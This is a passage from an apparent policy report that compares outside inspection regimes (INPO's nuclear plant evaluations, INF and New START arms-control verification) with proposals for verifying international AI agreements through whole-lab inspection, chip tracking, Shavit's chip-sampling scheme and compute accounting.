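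Ratings also affect what a utility pays for insurance. Plant owners insure their property through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual company that can read INPO's evaluations and charges less for plants with top ratings. It also expects its customers to belong to INPO, so a utility that left INPO might lose its coverage.

The public doesn't see the reports or the ratings. INPO encourages plants to show their results to the NRC. If INPO learns of a violation that a utility must report by law, it makes sure the NRC hears about it.

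### Peach Bottom

Philadelphia Electric ran the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania and owned it jointly with other utilities. The case is unusually well documented because the company sent the NRC a confidential letter that INPO's president, Zack Pate, had written to a committee of the company's board (Austin, 1988). The letter and its attachments cover three years of warnings.

INPO's evaluators found declining performance in December 1984 and told the company's top executives about a "pervasive unwillingness" among managers to enforce standards. They came back early, in December 1985, and rated the plant 5. In October 1986 they saw some improvement and changed the rating to 4. The regulator, the NRC, fined the company $200,000 in June 1986 for a series of operator errors, and in November the NRC's chairman met the company's chief executive privately.

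The NRC ordered the plant to shut down on 31 March 1987, after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from six General Electric engineers whom the plant's operating company had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers worked alongside the operators on every shift, and the operators resented them. The engineers told the operating company's managers first and went to the NRC when that achieved nothing.

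The oil spill commission credits INPO's inspectors with reporting the sleeping and prompting the shutdown. Pate's letter gives INPO a smaller role. INPO had seen that managers didn't enforce standards, but it didn't hear until May 1987, after the company's internal investigation, that nearly all the control room operators had allegedly slept or been inattentive at some point. INPO could easily have missed this because its evaluation teams come for two weeks on dates that the plant knows, and even very careless operators can stay awake on shift during a visit.

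INPO had more influence after the shutdown. The company blamed the plant's operators, but Pate told the board committee in August that the trouble came from headquarters, and that the company's recovery plan might satisfy the NRC without changing much. The NRC also rejected the company's explanation. In September INPO's evaluators found many of the same problems as before and returned the rating to 5. When INPO presented its findings on the corporate office in October, the chief executive asked, in effect, why INPO was telling him this when he had just reorganised.

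In December the company refused to let INPO read the records of the internal investigation, and agreed only after Pate argued that a safety organisation had a right to the facts. An INPO manager then went through about seven inches of interview notes, in which witnesses described video games, rubber band fights and an occasion when everyone in the control room was asleep.

In his letter of January 1988, Pate called the behaviour an embarrassment to the industry and the nation. He asked the company to send copies to its insurer, the plant's co-owners and the NRC. Several top executives eventually lost their jobs, and the NRC (1988) later imposed penalties on the company and some of its employees.

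It is hard to say how much of this was due to INPO. In his covering letter, Austin argued that Pate had raised no new substantive issues and that the company was already making major changes. Neither INPO's low ratings and private meetings nor the NRC's fine had achieved much in the two years before the shutdown. The company seems to have taken INPO and the NRC seriously only once it couldn't run the plant. INPO's main contribution was probably to persuade the board that replacing the operators wouldn't be enough.

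### Davis-Besse

On 5 March 2002, workers repairing a cracked nozzle at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole in the lid of the reactor vessel. *Lessons-Learned from Davis-Besse Reactor Vessel Head Degradation*, a summary of the NRC's inquiry, puts the hole's area at 20 to 30 square inches. The hole went through more than six and a half inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless steel lining to hold in the reactor's pressure. The lining was not designed to do that.

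The water that cools this kind of reactor contains boric acid. If a nozzle in the lid cracks, water can seep out and the acid can corrode the steel. Both the industry and its regulator, the NRC, knew this. According to the NRC brochure *Davis-Besse Reactor Pressure Vessel Head Degradation*, the industry concluded in 1993 that serious corrosion was unlikely because somebody would notice the leak first, and the NRC agreed.

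Three kinds of inspectors could have noticed the hole in the lid: the NRC's resident inspectors, who work at a plant full time; its specialists, who visit periodically; and INPO's teams, which came about every two years. GAO's inquiry into the NRC's oversight includes a picture of the rust and boric acid on the lid that the resident inspector was shown during the refuelling shutdown in 2000. He saw this warning sign, but it did not lead to the discovery of the hole.

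INPO's evaluators probably had less chance to see the lid. It is inside the containment building, where people can examine it closely only when the reactor is off, and a two-week visit often falls while the plant is running. INPO had sent specialist teams to check steam generators since 1996 but didn't start similar visits for boric acid corrosion until 2003. Its reports on Davis-Besse were confidential, so the public couldn't check whether its evaluators had raised the issue.

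Extra inspectors add less protection when they share an assumption. If three inspectors each have an independent 50% chance of missing a defect, all three will miss it 12.5% of the time. If they all believe that leaks are easy to spot and that rust on the lid is therefore harmless, the chance that all three miss the defect may be close to 50%. The 1993 belief came from the industry, and the regulator shared it.

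The date of the inspection also mattered. In 2001 the NRC asked plants like Davis-Besse about cracks in their nozzles. It prepared an order that would have shut Davis-Besse down for an inspection, then dropped the order and let the plant keep running. *Davis-Besse*, a presentation by the anti-nuclear group Nuclear Information and Resource Service, criticises this decision and the NRC's wider failure to enforce its rules.

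The delay left the plant running longer with only the lining in place, though it didn't create the hole, since rust was visible in 2000. Workers found the hole by chance because the cracked nozzle was in the same part of the lid, so postponing the nozzle inspection also postponed that discovery. A regulator who weighs the cost of a shutdown against the risk of the known problem will leave out the benefit of finding unexpected ones.

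An NRC task force later made 51 recommendations, and senior managers accepted all but two, according to the NRC's *Davis-Besse Lessons Learned Task Force*. In its own report, INPO blamed the plant's owner for putting production ahead of safety and warned that other plants might have the same problem. The public learned of these criticisms because someone leaked the report to the New York Times (Ideastream Public Media, 2002).

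### Whether plants became safer

American plants have improved a great deal since Three Mile Island. The table combines figures from INPO's 2007 report and its Senate testimony, which used the NRC's count of significant events.

| Measure | 1980s | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of the maximum possible | 63% (early 1980s) | Above 91% (2007) |
| Automatic emergency shutdowns per plant per year | 6 (early 1980s) | 0 at most plants (2007) |
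| Significant events per reactor per year | 2.38 (1985) | About 0.1 (1997) |

Workers' collective radiation dose and the rate of industrial accidents also fell to about a seventh of their level in the 1980s.

These figures can't show how much INPO contributed, because every American operator joined, leaving no plants outside INPO for comparison. The NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Operators gained experience, and many plants became part of larger fleets that could share what they learned. Owners closed some troubled reactors, which improved the average without improving the remaining plants. The oil spill commission concluded only that INPO appears to have helped.

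Some of the measures are also weak evidence about safety. A plant can raise its output by postponing a shutdown, which is sometimes the wrong decision, as it was at Davis-Besse. Counts of significant events leave out defects nobody has found yet. The corrosion at Davis-Besse, for example, developed while the industry's record looked better than ever.

### WANO before and after Fukushima

After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, operators around the world created the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), which organises reviews across borders. WANO has four regional centres. INPO runs the one in Atlanta, whose members include companies in Canada, Mexico, Romania, South Africa, China and the United Arab Emirates.

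Before the Fukushima accident of 2011, a WANO team reviewed each American plant about every six years, in place of one of INPO's evaluations. The method was similar, but some of the reviewers came from abroad. According to the NRC's report, WANO reviews and INPO visits now alternate at two-year intervals, so a WANO team comes about every four years. WANO and INPO have published joint standards so that reviewers judge plants in different countries by the same criteria.

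The Fukushima disaster gave operators a strong reason to strengthen WANO, because it showed that an accident in one country could threaten reactors in others. But the American changes had other causes too. INPO redesigned its visits in 2021 partly because plants were performing better and it wanted to concentrate on the weaker ones.

The total amount of inspection may not have grown. Over 12 years, an American plant used to get six visits from large teams, two of them from WANO. A strong plant may now get three visits from large teams, all from WANO, and three from much smaller INPO teams. A WANO team has about 18 to 25 people, while INPO's visits between WANO's now start with a core team of four and add more people depending on the plant's performance.

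INPO has partly made up for this with continuous monitoring, which it began in 2014. Its staff analyse operating data from every plant and discuss signs of decline with managers. That should catch gradual deterioration earlier than a visit every two years would. It is less likely to catch problems that the plant's own staff haven't recognised or reported, and plants with good data will have fewer outsiders on site to notice them.

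### Why peers can be strict

Utilities have reasons to be strict with each other that accounting firms mostly lacked. An accident at one plant could bring new rules or closures for all plants, and the utilities share their property insurer's losses because it is a mutual company.

American utilities also competed very little when they founded INPO, because most were local monopolies. A utility could therefore show its problems to evaluators from other utilities without losing customers to them. Some utilities compete now, and INPO forbids members to use its information for commercial advantage. Deloitte and Andersen competed for the same clients, as do the AI laboratories that have tested one another's models.

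Permanent INPO staff and people from several companies work on each evaluation, so a company that gets a bad rating has no single utility to retaliate against. INPO also doesn't lobby. By contrast, the oil spill commission found that the American Petroleum Institute's lobbying had compromised its work on safety standards. Industry officials told the commission that the standards had fallen to a level almost any company could meet.

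Finally, INPO depends on the NRC. INPO can suspend a member, which would threaten the member's insurance, but as of 2007 it had never done so. The commission says that a rating of 5 triggers a shutdown, yet Peach Bottom stayed open for more than a year after INPO first gave it that rating, until the NRC closed it. Peers therefore have less leverage when the regulator is reluctant to shut a plant, as the NRC was at Davis-Besse.

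### Whether the ratings should be public

The main objection to INPO's confidentiality is that it protects weak operators. Investors and people who live near a plant can't find out that other operators consider it badly run. If an accident at one plant hurts every utility, so does a scandal. The chief executives who could tell the public therefore have an incentive to be strict with weak operators privately but not to disclose the problems.

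INPO replies that its evaluators depend on frank conversations with plant staff, who need to know that outsiders won't use what they say against the plant. The leaked report on Davis-Besse gives this some support, since INPO was willing to criticise the whole industry in a document it expected to keep private. But confidentiality also kept that criticism from the public until the leak.

The argument for confidentiality is stronger for interviews than for ratings, because a single number doesn't reveal who said what. Still, if ratings were public, evaluators might hesitate to give a plant a 4 when that could start a campaign to close it.

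A compromise would be to publish criticism only if the company fails to act on it, as the accounting regulator does with problems in a firm's quality controls. If INPO had given Philadelphia Electric 12 months to fix the problems it raised in January 1986, the public could have read about them almost three months before the NRC closed the plant.

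## Arms control inspections by rival states

Nuclear utilities can be frank with one another because an accident at one plant hurts them all. Frankness is harder for rival states that inspect each other's weapons. Their inspectors are less likely to be lenient than accounting firms were, because the inspectors' government wants to know about any violation, but the host expects them to look for military secrets too. According to The American Conservative, the Soviet Union refused on-site inspections for decades because it feared that the United States would use the inspectors as spies.

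The Soviet Union accepted on-site inspections in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of December 1987, in which it and the United States agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Each side declared where it kept these missiles and the equipment for them. The State Department's *Fact Sheet* (2001) counts 133 declared facilities in the Soviet Union and 31 in the United States. Each side's inspectors visited all of the other's facilities to check the declarations and watched the other side destroy its missiles, 1,846 Soviet and 846 American.

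Each side could also make short-notice inspections, 20 a year at first and 10 a year by the end. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Closeout Inspections*, up to ten inspectors had 24 hours to check any declared site, including closed ones. Both sides had the same quota, but in the early years 20 visits could reach 65% of the American sites and only 15% of the Soviet ones. Over 13 years, the United States carried out 851 inspections of all kinds, while the Soviet Union and its successors carried out 540.

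A visit to a declared site can't reveal missiles kept somewhere else. In March 1990 it came out that East Germany had secretly held 24 Soviet-made SS-23s, a type the INF Treaty banned. The Soviets said they had handed the missiles over before the treaty took effect and so didn't have to declare them, and that East Germany had never signed it. This explanation didn't satisfy American officials, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Sends Arms Pact Protest to Soviets* (1990).

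### Watching the gate at Votkinsk

The treaty banned producing these missiles as well as possessing them. The production ban was hard to check at the missile factory in Votkinsk, a closed Soviet city. The factory had assembled the banned SS-20 and still assembled the SS-25, a legal long-range missile with a similar first stage. The two missiles also travelled in similar canisters on similar railcars.

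The negotiators let each side station up to 30 inspectors outside one plant for up to 13 years. The Americans went to Votkinsk, and the Soviets went to a plant in Magna, Utah, that had made rocket motors for the banned Pershing II missile. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*, inspectors could watch the exits day and night and patrol the perimeter, but they couldn't go inside.

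At Magna, 400 to 500 vehicles entered and left each week. The Soviet inspectors used a measuring tape and a fixed rod to check any cargo that might be as large as a Pershing II's first stage. According to the Federation of American Scientists, General Lajoie, who oversaw the preparations, told reporters that American escorts would accompany the inspectors "to make sure they do what they have to, but no more". The Americans at Votkinsk lived in a compound of about 2.5 acres. They had to ask a day in advance to leave it, and an escort always went with them.

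The inspectors needed to tell the banned SS-20 missile from the legal SS-25 without learning much about the SS-25. The SS-20's second stage was 2.87 metres long and the SS-25's was 3.07 metres, so measuring the stage's length was enough. The United States built an X-ray system called CargoScan to measure it through the canister. US inspectors could also pick eight canisters a year and look inside.

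Random openings gave inspectors a closer look at a few missiles, while CargoScan could check every missile that left the plant but would show little besides its dimensions. If the factory shipped 100 missiles a year and 10 of them were SS-20s, eight random openings would find at least one SS-20 about 58% of the time. If only one was an SS-20, the chance would be 8%.

The Soviets still worried that the X-ray machine would show too much. In March 1990 they objected that it didn't match its agreed description and moved three missiles out of the plant without letting the Americans X-ray them. The inspectors examined the railcars by hand and had one canister opened. The American secretary of state protested to the Soviet foreign minister, and both governments sent experts to Votkinsk. After five days of talks, they agreed on technical changes, and the machine was working by the end of the month,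 according to the Federation of American Scientists.

The inspectors had therefore been at Votkinsk for about 20 months before their main instrument worked. Until then, they relied on external measurements and the eight openings a year. Having more than one method was useful because they could keep inspecting while diplomats argued about the X-rays.

Inspections ended on schedule in May 2001, although the ban on the missiles had no end date. In February 2019 the United States gave notice that it was leaving the treaty, citing Russian violations (Congressional Research Service, *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty*). Continuing the inspections might not have prevented this, because inspectors could visit only declared sites and watch one factory, so Russia could have developed a new missile elsewhere.

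### Counting warheads under New START

New START, which the United States and Russia signed in 2010, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads. Each country can count the other's missile silos by satellite, but one missile may carry several warheads, so each side had to tell the other how many warheads it had deployed and let inspectors check.

New START allowed each side 18 inspections a year. Ten, called Type One, could go to bases with deployed weapons, and the other eight to sites with only non-deployed ones, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, the host first declared how many re-entry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads, sat on each deployed missile. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its re-entry vehicles. The Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance* explains that the host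 could cover the re-entry vehicles, so inspectors could count them without seeing what they looked like.

The order of these steps matters because the host had to commit to a number for every missile before it knew which one the inspectors would open. A single count therefore tested the whole list. KPMG's leaked list of audits shows what can happen when the inspected party learns the choice in advance.

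Ten missiles a year is still a small sample, so the method was much better at finding large violations than small ones. If Russia had put an undeclared warhead on 10% of its missiles and the inspectors chose at random, they would have had a 65% chance of finding at least one in a year. At 2%, the chance would have been only 18%. Inspectors could improve these odds by choosing bases where intelligence suggested a problem, and even one false declaration would have been a serious embarrassment for Russia.

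How New START's inspection coverage compares with START I's depends on how one counts visits. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation notes that START I allowed 28 inspections a year at 70 sites, while New START allowed 18 a year at 35 Russian sites, or about 29% more visits per site. The Center also cites Admiral Mullen's statement that New START had almost twice as many inspections per facility. This is right only if each Type One visit counts as two, on the grounds that it checked what had taken two visits under START I.

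### How the visits stopped

The two countries made 328 inspections between them, close to the maximum for the nine years of visits. They agreed to pause inspections in March 2020 because of COVID-19. When the United States tried to restart them in August 2022, Russia refused, claiming the plan gave the Americans "unilateral advantages". The United States replied that Russian inspectors had visas and could fly in, according to the Arms Control Association's *Understanding the Dispute Over New START*.

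The treaty's commission for settling such disputes was due to meet in Cairo that November. Russia called off the meeting the day before and later linked its decision to the war in Ukraine, the Arms Control Association reports. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty and stopped sending data. The United States then withheld its own data and stopped facilitating Russian inspections. New START expired on 5 February 2026. In late September the Kremlin said that talks on a replacement should already have begun (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

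Without inspections, the United States could no longer rule out small violations. In its last data exchange, in September 2022, Russia declared 1,549 warheads, one below the limit. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025), the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits in 2024, but said that it might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit for part of the year. The department added that inspections and data would not have removed all the uncertainty. This fits the arithmetic above, since inspectors checking ten missiles a year would often have missed a small excess.

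### Inspectors from an institution

States can also leave inspections to an international body. In *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari used a database at Uppsala University to study who does the inspecting in 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 arms control treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, 95% of the mechanisms relied on the parties to inspect each other. In treaties with more members, 47.4% used inspectors from an institution, about ten times the rate in two-country treaties.

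One reason to leave inspections to an institution is that states inspecting each other need a separate agreement for each pair. Two countries need only one agreement, but 100 countries that all inspected one another would need 4,950. An institution's findings are also harder to dismiss as politically motivated, and institutions can invest in equipment that runs all the time. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that institutions' inspectors used remote monitoring, such as cameras and seals, at eight to nine times the rate of inspectors sent by rival states.

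The analysis came from a two-day research event in April 2026, and its percentages are based on small counts, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues don't report. If every mechanism belongs to one of the two groups, the only whole numbers that fit are 3 of 61 mechanisms in two-country treaties and 18 of 38 in the others. Reclassifying two of those 38 would change the 47.4% by about five percentage points. Several mechanisms also come from the same treaty, so they aren't independent choices. The main limitation is that the data describe what negotiators agreed to, so they can't be used to tell which kind of inspector finds more violations.

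The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons, is the best-known institution of this kind. It carries out about 3,000 verification activities a year at more than 1,300 facilities. Before 1991, it visited the nuclear sites Iraq had declared but missed an undeclared weapons programme, which more visits to those sites would not have revealed.

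The Additional Protocol, which countries can add to their existing IAEA agreements, was a response to this problem. A country that accepts it has to declare more of its nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places, including some outside its declared nuclear sites. Inspectors can then look for things missing from the original declaration, though they still need some reason to look in a particular place.

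Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a member that suspects another of cheating can ask the convention's inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, to conduct a "challenge inspection" of the suspected site. No member has ever requested one. Andersson Sundén and colleagues suggest that governments hesitate to make a formal accusation when the suspected violator has a powerful ally.

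An accuser also takes a risk when it is probably right. Suppose a government is 70% sure that a site holds banned weapons, and thinks inspectors would find them only half the time if they are there, because the host might move them first. The inspectors then have a 65% chance of finding nothing, which would make the accuser look foolish or malicious. The accuser may also have to reveal how it learned about the site. All the members would benefit from exposing a violation, but the accuser would bear most of these risks, so each member may prefer to wait for another to make the accusation.

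If potential violators expect this, challenge inspections do little to deter them, however harsh the penalty.

Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that under a future AI treaty, unusual patterns in computing, such as in electricity use or chip exports, should trigger an inspection automatically, so that no one has to make an accusation. The threshold would be hard to set, because a company that opens a new data centre for ordinary customers may also produce an unusual pattern, and a treaty body that inspected every one would soon run short of inspectors. It might also struggle to hire them. Andersson Sundén and colleagues estimate that inspectors at the existing bodies earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at leading AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

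### Whole-lab inspection

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (August 2026) proposes a system closer to the older model, in which rivals inspect each other. If the United States and China agreed to slow down AI development, each would send inspectors to work inside the other's leading AI companies. The inspectors would have broad physical access to offices and data centres. They could question employees and read internal messages, work logs, code and records of computer use, but couldn't change anything. The article calls this "whole-lab inspection" and argues that, without any new technology, it could enforce detailed rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves.

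The proposal assumes that the necessary records already exist. AI companies save logs of their experiments and of the jobs they run on their chips, and, according to the article, most also record employees' screens and keystrokes. Inspectors would only need permission to read these records. They could use AI systems to search them for suspicious activity and then investigate in person.

But companies keep these logs for their own use, so they have little reason to falsify them. Once a rival's inspectors read the logs, a company that wanted to cheat could run a forbidden experiment on machines that don't report to the main system, or describe it as permitted safety work. The article suggests that a company's own AI agents might help inspectors search, but this would give the company influence over what the inspectors find. Outside AI systems would avoid that problem but would still depend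 on the company's records being complete.

The inspectors would also have to make harder judgements than those at Votkinsk, where a legal missile and a banned one differed by 20 centimetres. The same chips can run a service for customers or train a new model, and the same training methods can make a model safer or more capable. Two honest experts might disagree about which they were seeing. Inspectors on site could ask the researchers what an experiment was for, but a researcher who wanted to mislead them would usually know more about the experiment than they did.

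In response to fears of espionage, the article argues that AI companies' secrets leak anyway. Employees change jobs, publish their research and discuss breakthroughs in internal chats that many colleagues can read. A foreign government can also bribe or coerce staff or break into the company's computers. On this view, letting Chinese inspectors into an American company would give away little that China couldn't already get.

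This is the weakest part of the argument. A spy gets some documents, often late, and can't be sure they are complete. An inspector with access to the code and the researchers would learn what works, what has failed and what the company plans to try next. Companies can also improve their security against theft, but can do little about an inspector whom a treaty entitles to read everything. The country with the better technology would lose more, so it would have more reason to refuse inspections.

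American and Russian inspectors counted warheads by hand at each other's bases, but they had much less access than inspecting a whole AI lab would give. New START inspectors saw covered re-entry vehicles on one missile per visit, and the Soviets delayed the CargoScan X-ray scanner over how much of a missile it would show. Knowing that a missile carries six warheads doesn't help anyone build a warhead, whereas an AI company's code is itself the valuable secret. Governments could reduce the risk of leaks by making inspectors read the logs in a secure room and leave without notes, but a skilled engineer could still remember the main ideas.

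Finally, the proposal assumes that neither country could hide a large AI project outside the inspected companies. Only a few firms make advanced chips, so inspectors could examine their production and sales records and compare the total with the number of chips that AI companies declare. Satellite images and electricity use would provide a further check.

This would make it hard to hide a project as large as the biggest ones, but a smaller one might still fit within the margin of error. If inspectors could account for 98% of 10 million chips, the other 200,000 would be enough for a serious research programme. Some of the missing chips would have broken or been lost by accident, so it would be hard to accuse anyone. A government could also put a project in a classified military facility and refuse to let inspectors in. The other side would then know the government was hiding something, but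 not whether it was breaking the agreement. Technical checks on the chips themselves might help narrow these gaps.

The article says the main thing missing is political will. New START suggests that political will also has to last. Inspections worked for nine years and then stopped, and neither the treaty's commission nor American protests could restart them. Losing access would probably matter sooner with AI. A country can't rebuild its missile force in a few months, so an old count of warheads remains useful for a while. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI capability change at 6 to 24 months, so what inspectors knew about a company would soon be out of date.

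According to the article, if either side refused or withdrew access, the other could still slow it down with export controls, cyberattacks on training runs or sabotage of chip suppliers. That threat might discourage a country from expelling inspectors, but it would also make the country more reluctant to admit them, because people who had spent months studying its data centres would know where to attack.

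## Inspecting AI compute

Whole-lab inspection would expose almost everything in an AI company to a rival, so some researchers have looked for ways to inspect only its compute. Chips are easier to inspect than ideas because training a leading model takes thousands of chips, which use a lot of electricity and which few companies can make. According to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

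An inspector might test four claims about a company's chips, and evidence for one may be useless for testing the others. For example, a company can prove it has 100,000 chips in Texas without showing what it does with them.

| Claim | Main evidence | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How many chips the company has | Sales records, counts during site visits | Sellers have records; full counts by inspectors are only proposed |
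| Where the chips are | Site visits, location software | In use for some chips, mainly to enforce US export rules |
| How much processing went to each purpose | Job logs, power use | At least one company logs research jobs centrally; outside audits are only proposed |
| What a particular job was | Records from the chip, re-running a sample of the work | Proposals and early research |

Checks on location are furthest along because the United States restricts exports of advanced chips. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that Nvidia's location software covers more than 100,000 of its data centre chips. Nvidia will require foreign companies that rent out AI chips to install the software, and plans to visit sites after delivery. Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* reports that in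 2026 a House committee passed the Chip Security Act, which would require location tracking for exported advanced chips.

A chip's location doesn't reveal who is using it, since customers can rent chips over the internet from another country. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) describes an American rule of November 2026 meant to address this. Exporters need a licence to supply any data centre that will give companies from China and certain other countries access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Data centres must also check who owns their customers. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

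Power use shows roughly how hard the chips are working but not what they are working on. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, expect that identifying jobs from power use will be difficult if a government is trying to mislead the inspectors. Power readings are more useful for checking whether the declared jobs account for all the electricity a data centre uses. If they account for only 80%, the inspector knows to ask about the rest.

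Job logs are more informative. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced Control Room, which gives each research job an ID and checks that ID whenever the job requests output from a model. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that it already covers OpenAI's research infrastructure. OpenAI built it to stop dangerous jobs quickly, not to satisfy inspectors, and it may not capture work that never requests a model's output. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that OpenAI has published no independent test results. Still, an auditor studying how OpenAI uses its research chips would now have a central log to start from.

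### Shavit's sampling scheme

Most proposals for checking what chips have done build on *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), whose title refers to a language model. Shavit wanted a way for governments to detect large training runs that broke agreed rules, without watching every chip or reading every company's code.

In his scheme, software built into each chip interrupts the chip's work at random moments and copies some of the model's *weights*, the numbers it learns during training, from the chip's memory. The owner stores the copy, and the chip keeps only a *hash*, a short code computed from the copied data. The owner can therefore keep the model secret, but can't later pass off another model as the one the chip was training, because almost any change to the data would produce a different hash.

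An inspector then picks chips at random from a list of all the chips the owner has. She checks each chip's serial number, reads its hashes and looks for signs of tampering. She can do this at the data centre or have the chips brought to a neutral site.

The owner must account for every hash with a record of the training run behind it, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. A genuine record shows whether the run followed the rules. Repeating a whole run to check its record would take as much compute as the original, so Shavit looks for tests that use less compute and would expose a false record. Shavit would treat a refusal to cooperate as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

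The number of chips to inspect depends mainly on the share of them that a forbidden run would use. For a run that lasts a year, his formula reduces to

n = ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − u × r)

where n is the number of inspections a year, p the desired chance of detection, u the share of the owner's chips in the run, and r the chance that a chip saves at least one record in a 30-day monitoring period. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a record every ten days on average, which makes r about 0.95. If the run uses 1% of the chips, a 90% chance of detection takes about 240 inspections a year, or 20 a month. The number is the same for an owner with 10,000 chips and one with 10 million.

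A training run of a given size is harder to detect when its owner has more chips. Shavit calculates that detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations would take 771 inspections a year if the owner had 100,000 H100 chips, and about 77,000 if the owner had 10 million. A run 13 times as large would take 60 and about 6,000 inspections a year, respectively.

He also estimated the staff needed to look for runs of 10²⁵ operations anywhere in the world. With 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, inspectors would have to examine about 232,000 a year. If each inspector could examine 1,000, this would take 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 the IAEA had in 2021. Ten times as many chips would require ten times as many inspectors. Raising the threshold as the largest models grow would keep the number down, but inspectors would then ignore runs that were once considered large enough to worry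 about.

Shavit acknowledged that companies had already bought hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. The same chips also run climate models and other scientific work, and he knew of no simple way to tell such jobs from AI training. Owners would therefore have to exempt some chips, and the guarantee would cover only the chips they allowed to be monitored.

### What records add

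Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 1,000 of them for undeclared work. An inspector who examines 300 random chips while the work is under way has about a 95% chance of picking at least one of the 1,000.

Now suppose the work lasts one month in twelve and leaves no record. A visit on a random date has a one in twelve chance of falling in the right month, so the overall chance of detection is about 8%. Checking all 100,000 chips would raise it only to 8.3%.

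Records let the inspector see work that has already finished. The table assumes one visit on a random date, a sample of 300 chips, and Shavit's rate of one record every ten days.

| How long the records last | Chance that the visit finds the work |
|---|---|
| No records | 8% |
| Three months | About 31% |
| A year | About 94% |

The last figure is slightly below 95% because about one chip in 20 would happen to save nothing during the month. A company that inspectors visit once a year should therefore keep its records for at least a year.

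The records must also be tamper-evident, meaning that the inspector can tell if someone has changed or removed them. If the company can secretly edit its logs, the chance of detection may fall back to 8%. But if the inspector already holds the hashes, even advance notice does little harm, because the company can't clean up its past chip use the way a restaurant can clean its kitchen before a visit.

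The 300 chips also have to come from the whole fleet. If the company keeps its chips in 100 halls of 1,000 and the undeclared work fills one hall, checking 100 chips in each of three random halls would save on travel but have only a 3% chance of finding that work. Bringing chips to a central site, or collecting their hashes electronically, would make it cheaper to spread the sample across halls.

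### Watching chips from outside

Shavit's scheme relies heavily on security features inside the chips. Later proposals add devices outside them, and people.

Scher and Thiergart describe *compute accounting*, in which a data centre declares all its jobs and inspectors verify a sample. The inspectors then calculate whether the remaining processing time is enough for a violation. For example, 100,000 chips provide 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If verified jobs account for 70 million, the other 2 million equal almost 2,800 chips running all month. That might be too little to break a rule about the largest models but enough to break a stricter one.

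Another proposal is to restrict the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips could have fast links to one another and a slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's answers to customers, but not the much larger flow of data needed to train a big model efficiently across many groups. Inspectors could check these connections without seeing any code. Scher and Thiergart judged that most of the methods they reviewed needed years of research, but that physical access could often take the place of missing technology.

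Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, combine several methods into six layers:

- security features in the chips
- network taps, which copy the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure things like power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- the work of national intelligence agencies

Baker and colleagues think that each layer could verify compliance on its own once fully developed. For now, they expect that a determined state could get around the layers that depend on technology. Whistleblower programmes and interviews could start much sooner, but their success depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are.

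Six layers would add less protection if they shared a weakness, as the inspectors at Davis-Besse did. For example, network taps and power sensors would both miss anything in a data centre that inspectors don't know exists.

The 2026 working draft *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* describes a system that engineers could add to existing data centres. Network taps would hash the traffic entering and leaving each group of chips. The inspectors would receive the hashes, while the company kept the data. Later, the inspectors would pick some hashes at random, and the company would have to bring the matching data to a sealed room in its own building.

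In that room, separate computers trusted by the company, the inspectors and a third party would check the data against the hashes, repeat the computation and test whether it was allowed. Only a short verdict would leave the room, and only if the computers agreed. Engineers have built some of the parts but not the whole system. The draft's target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

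This design samples pieces of work instead of chips, which makes large samples practical. The draft gives an example that uses a *zero-knowledge proof*, a cryptographic method that lets a company prove it did a computation as claimed without revealing the data. A company with 200,000 chips answers 17 billion requests a day with a fairly small model. If it sets aside 100 chips to produce proofs, it can prove about 11,000 answers a day. If all of them pass, the inspector can be 95% confident that less than 0.028% of the day's work broke the rules, though that could still be almost 5 million requests.

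Readers of the draft questioned whether repeating a computation would give exactly the same result, since small differences in software can change the last digits. The author replied that exact repetition works for most systems that answer requests, and one critic accepted this. Training is harder to repeat, so the author suggested leaving it out at first and auditing finished models in the meantime.

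### Rules on how companies use their compute

Compute accounting could also enforce rules about how a company divides its chips between purposes. In August 2026 the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposed such rules to slow AI development in the United States. Companies would have to use at least 70% of their compute for *external inference*, which means running existing models for customers. At least 25% would go to safety research that they publish, or to outside non-profits doing such research. That would leave at most 5% for making models more capable.

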